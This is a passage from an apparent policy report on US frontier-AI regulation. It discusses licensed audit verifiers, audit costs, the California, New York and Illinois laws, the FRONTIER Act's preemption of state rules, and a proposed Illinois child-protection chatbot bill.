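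People also disagree about how much detail to put in the law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom adds that competing verifiers would improve their methods. But competition could also reward the verifier that asks the fewest questions, so this argument depends on the government being willing to revoke licences. A flexible law may also leave developers unsure what it requires. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and a test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks is not much more specific.

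Opponents of heavier regulation worry most about slowing innovation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, argues for light-touch rules that address the main concerns, and notes that the administration also wants light-touch rules and could veto a bill. The direct cost of an audit is a weak objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs well under $1 million, and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Delays and staff time could cost much more than the auditor's fee, but neither side has good figures for them.

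Companies also dislike having to satisfy several states at once. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state senate, said the state was "not willing to wait for Congress to act". Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois represent about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal law instead if the state finds it at least equivalent, including on outside audits.

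The FRONTIER Act would go further and override state rules. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The revised bill won over some sceptics. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, US policy director at Brundage's institute, AVERI, praised its auditing provisions and narrower override of state law.

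The override covers state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. States could still protect minors from AI and regulate companies that deploy it, as long as they imposed no duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models. Rules for deployment are easy to separate from rules for development when a bank licenses a developer's model, but this is much harder when one company does both.

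A state could probably still require an outside audit of sexual images, because the bill overrides state audit rules only where they concern catastrophic risks. The bill's clause on incident reports is broader and includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation", so a company might challenge a state law that made it report a broken image filter, unless the law was about protecting minors.

Illinois legislators have considered a bill that addresses chatbots more directly. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan. Its synopsis mentions outside audits of large frontier developers. A company that develops a frontier model and runs its own chatbot would probably fall into both categories, so an auditor examining its tests for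 weapons risks could also be asked to check how its chatbot responds to children.
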